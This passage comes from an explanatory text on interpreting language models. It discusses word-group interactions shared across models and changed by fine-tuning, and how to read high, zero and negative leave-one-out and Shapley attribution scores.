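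The multiple-choice format limits what the interactions describe, because the fragment is a single letter. A group of words can raise the probability of "B" by supporting option B or by making another option less plausible. The researchers repeated their analysis on Dolly-15k, a dataset of open-ended instructions, mainly with Llama 2 models. They also tried paraphrases and reordered instructions. The four factors and the advantage of small groups appeared again, so the format alone probably doesn't produce them.

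Interaction stability was associated with how consistently the models chose the same answer across prompts. This is the finding most clearly about the models, while the exact share of unstable interactions depends much more on the method. Whether the instability comes from the models or the method, a list of important word groups for one prompt may not apply to a trivial rewording of it.

### Interactions that different models share

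A pattern found in several models might be less likely to be an accident of one model's training. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared interactions across pairs of models on financial texts and encyclopedia articles. They selected ten meaningful words at random from each prompt and left the rest of the text in place. They counted an interaction as shared if the method found it in both models with the same sign.

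For each predicted token, each model shared 2 to 22 interactions with the other model and had 58 to 78 that the other lacked. Shared interactions usually involved fewer words and had larger effects. Their effects on the score also cancelled one another less.

We can compare these counts with chance. Ten words form 1,023 groups, each with one possible AND interaction and one possible OR interaction, which makes 2,046 in total. If two models each had 80 of these chosen at random, they would share about three, and about half of those would have the same sign. Only the upper end of the observed range is far above this chance level.

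Small groups of words are also more likely to be shared by chance. Ten words form 45 possible pairs but 252 possible groups of five, so two random selections of the same number of groups would overlap more if the groups were pairs. This could partly explain the finding that shared interactions are simpler.

Lou and colleagues also measured how much of the prediction came from shared interactions. They added up the shared effects and the other effects separately, then compared the sizes of the two totals. Shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the combined size in the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, and a smaller percentage in older models such as BERT.

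Interactions with opposite signs cancel, which strongly affects this result. Suppose the shared interactions add up to 3, while the others are +5 and −4. The others have a net effect of only 1, so the shared portion is 75%, even though the others are three times as large before they cancel. The calculation also leaves out the score that remains when all ten words are hidden, so it describes how much of the net effect of those words the models share, not how much of the whole prediction.

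The choice of output also makes agreement more likely, because for each pair, Lou and colleagues selected a token that both models ranked highly. Words that raise the probability of such a token are more likely to have the same effect in both models. The results are evidence of overlap on ordinary next-word predictions, without the multiple-choice format. They don't establish that two models reach an answer by the same internal steps, and the study did not include large closed models.

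### What fine-tuning removes and adds

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples of desired outputs. The examples came from data on emotions, law and general instructions. At successive stages of training, the researchers recorded which original interactions had disappeared, which remained and which new ones had emerged.

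Most of the lost interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. Lost interactions usually involved many words, had effects that almost completely cancelled out, and were almost never present in a comparison model. The remaining interactions involved fewer words, and in most cases the comparison model shared more than half of their total strength.

A few new interactions emerged early in training, and these were also more likely to be shared. Later training added many more, mostly among large groups whose effects cancelled. These later interactions appeared while the gap between the model's error on training examples and on unseen examples was growing, which is a sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning first removes noise and then adds it back, and suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training.

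They tested how useful each group of interactions was by calculating predictions from that group alone. Predictions from the interactions that remained had lower error on unseen examples than predictions from those that disappeared. This is better evidence of usefulness than the size of a group. However, adding up a selected set of interactions is not the same as running a model that has only those interactions, because the parts of a neural network don't correspond to them one by one.

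Interactions that cancel each other can still be meaningful. For example, the AND interactions of two identical messages partly cancel, but together they correctly describe repeated information. Using OR interactions as well can reduce this cancellation, but the interactions that still cancel are not necessarily noise.

Hiding words also makes the results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues replaced sampled words with a vector meant to contain no information. If fine-tuning changes how a model responds to that vector, interactions can appear or disappear even though the model handles normal prompts as before. And if a model learns to give an answer even when the sampled words are hidden, the gain counts towards the baseline rather than the interactions. A model that gains few reliable new interactions may therefore still have learned a lot. All the experiments used LoRA, which trains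 a small set of added weights, so the timing may differ when training changes the whole model.

### Reading a high contribution

Suppose a model writes "The committee meets on Tuesday", and the secretary's message has a high leave-one-out score. We can conclude that the model would have given this sentence a lower probability if the message had been removed in the same way and the rest of the input left unchanged. The sentence could still be false. For example, the planted passages about a 1967 iPhone had a decisive effect on a false answer.

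A high score also doesn't show that the model would have written something else without that part of the input. If removing the message lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.95 to 0.60, "Tuesday" is still the most likely word. The score may also depend on another source, because the message might affect the probability only when the room booking is present.

A message can raise the probability of a full sentence without affecting the words that contain the fact, such as "Tuesday", so those words are worth scoring separately.

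### Reading a contribution of zero

A zero leave-one-out score allows only the conclusion that removing this part, with the others in place, did not change the fragment's score. It doesn't justify removing the source from a list of evidence. A reader may still need it to check the sentence, even if the model knew the answer. Further tests can separate three common reasons for a zero:

| Possible reason | Test | Expected result |
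|---|---|---|
| Another source repeats the information | Remove both sources | The probability falls |
| The model already knows the answer | Remove all the sources | The probability stays high |
| The source influenced earlier words in the answer | Score the earlier words without the source | Their probability falls |

If the model can give the answer without the source, replacing the fact in the source with a plausible alternative can show whether the output would follow the source when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The replacement can't show whether the original sentence came from the source or from training, because the two agreed.

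A Shapley value of zero has a different meaning, because it is an average over many partial inputs. A source might raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, which would be visible in the individual score differences but not in their average.

### Reading a negative contribution

A negative leave-one-out score means that removing the source makes the sentence *more* probable, so the model wrote the sentence despite the source's effect. The source may contradict the sentence, as an old booking for Wednesday would, but it may also agree with it. If the source says that the committee meets on the 14th, and the 14th is a Tuesday, the model may shift some probability from "Tuesday" to "the 14th". Scoring both expressions can reveal this shift, because removing the source would then make "Tuesday" more probable and "the 14th" less probable.
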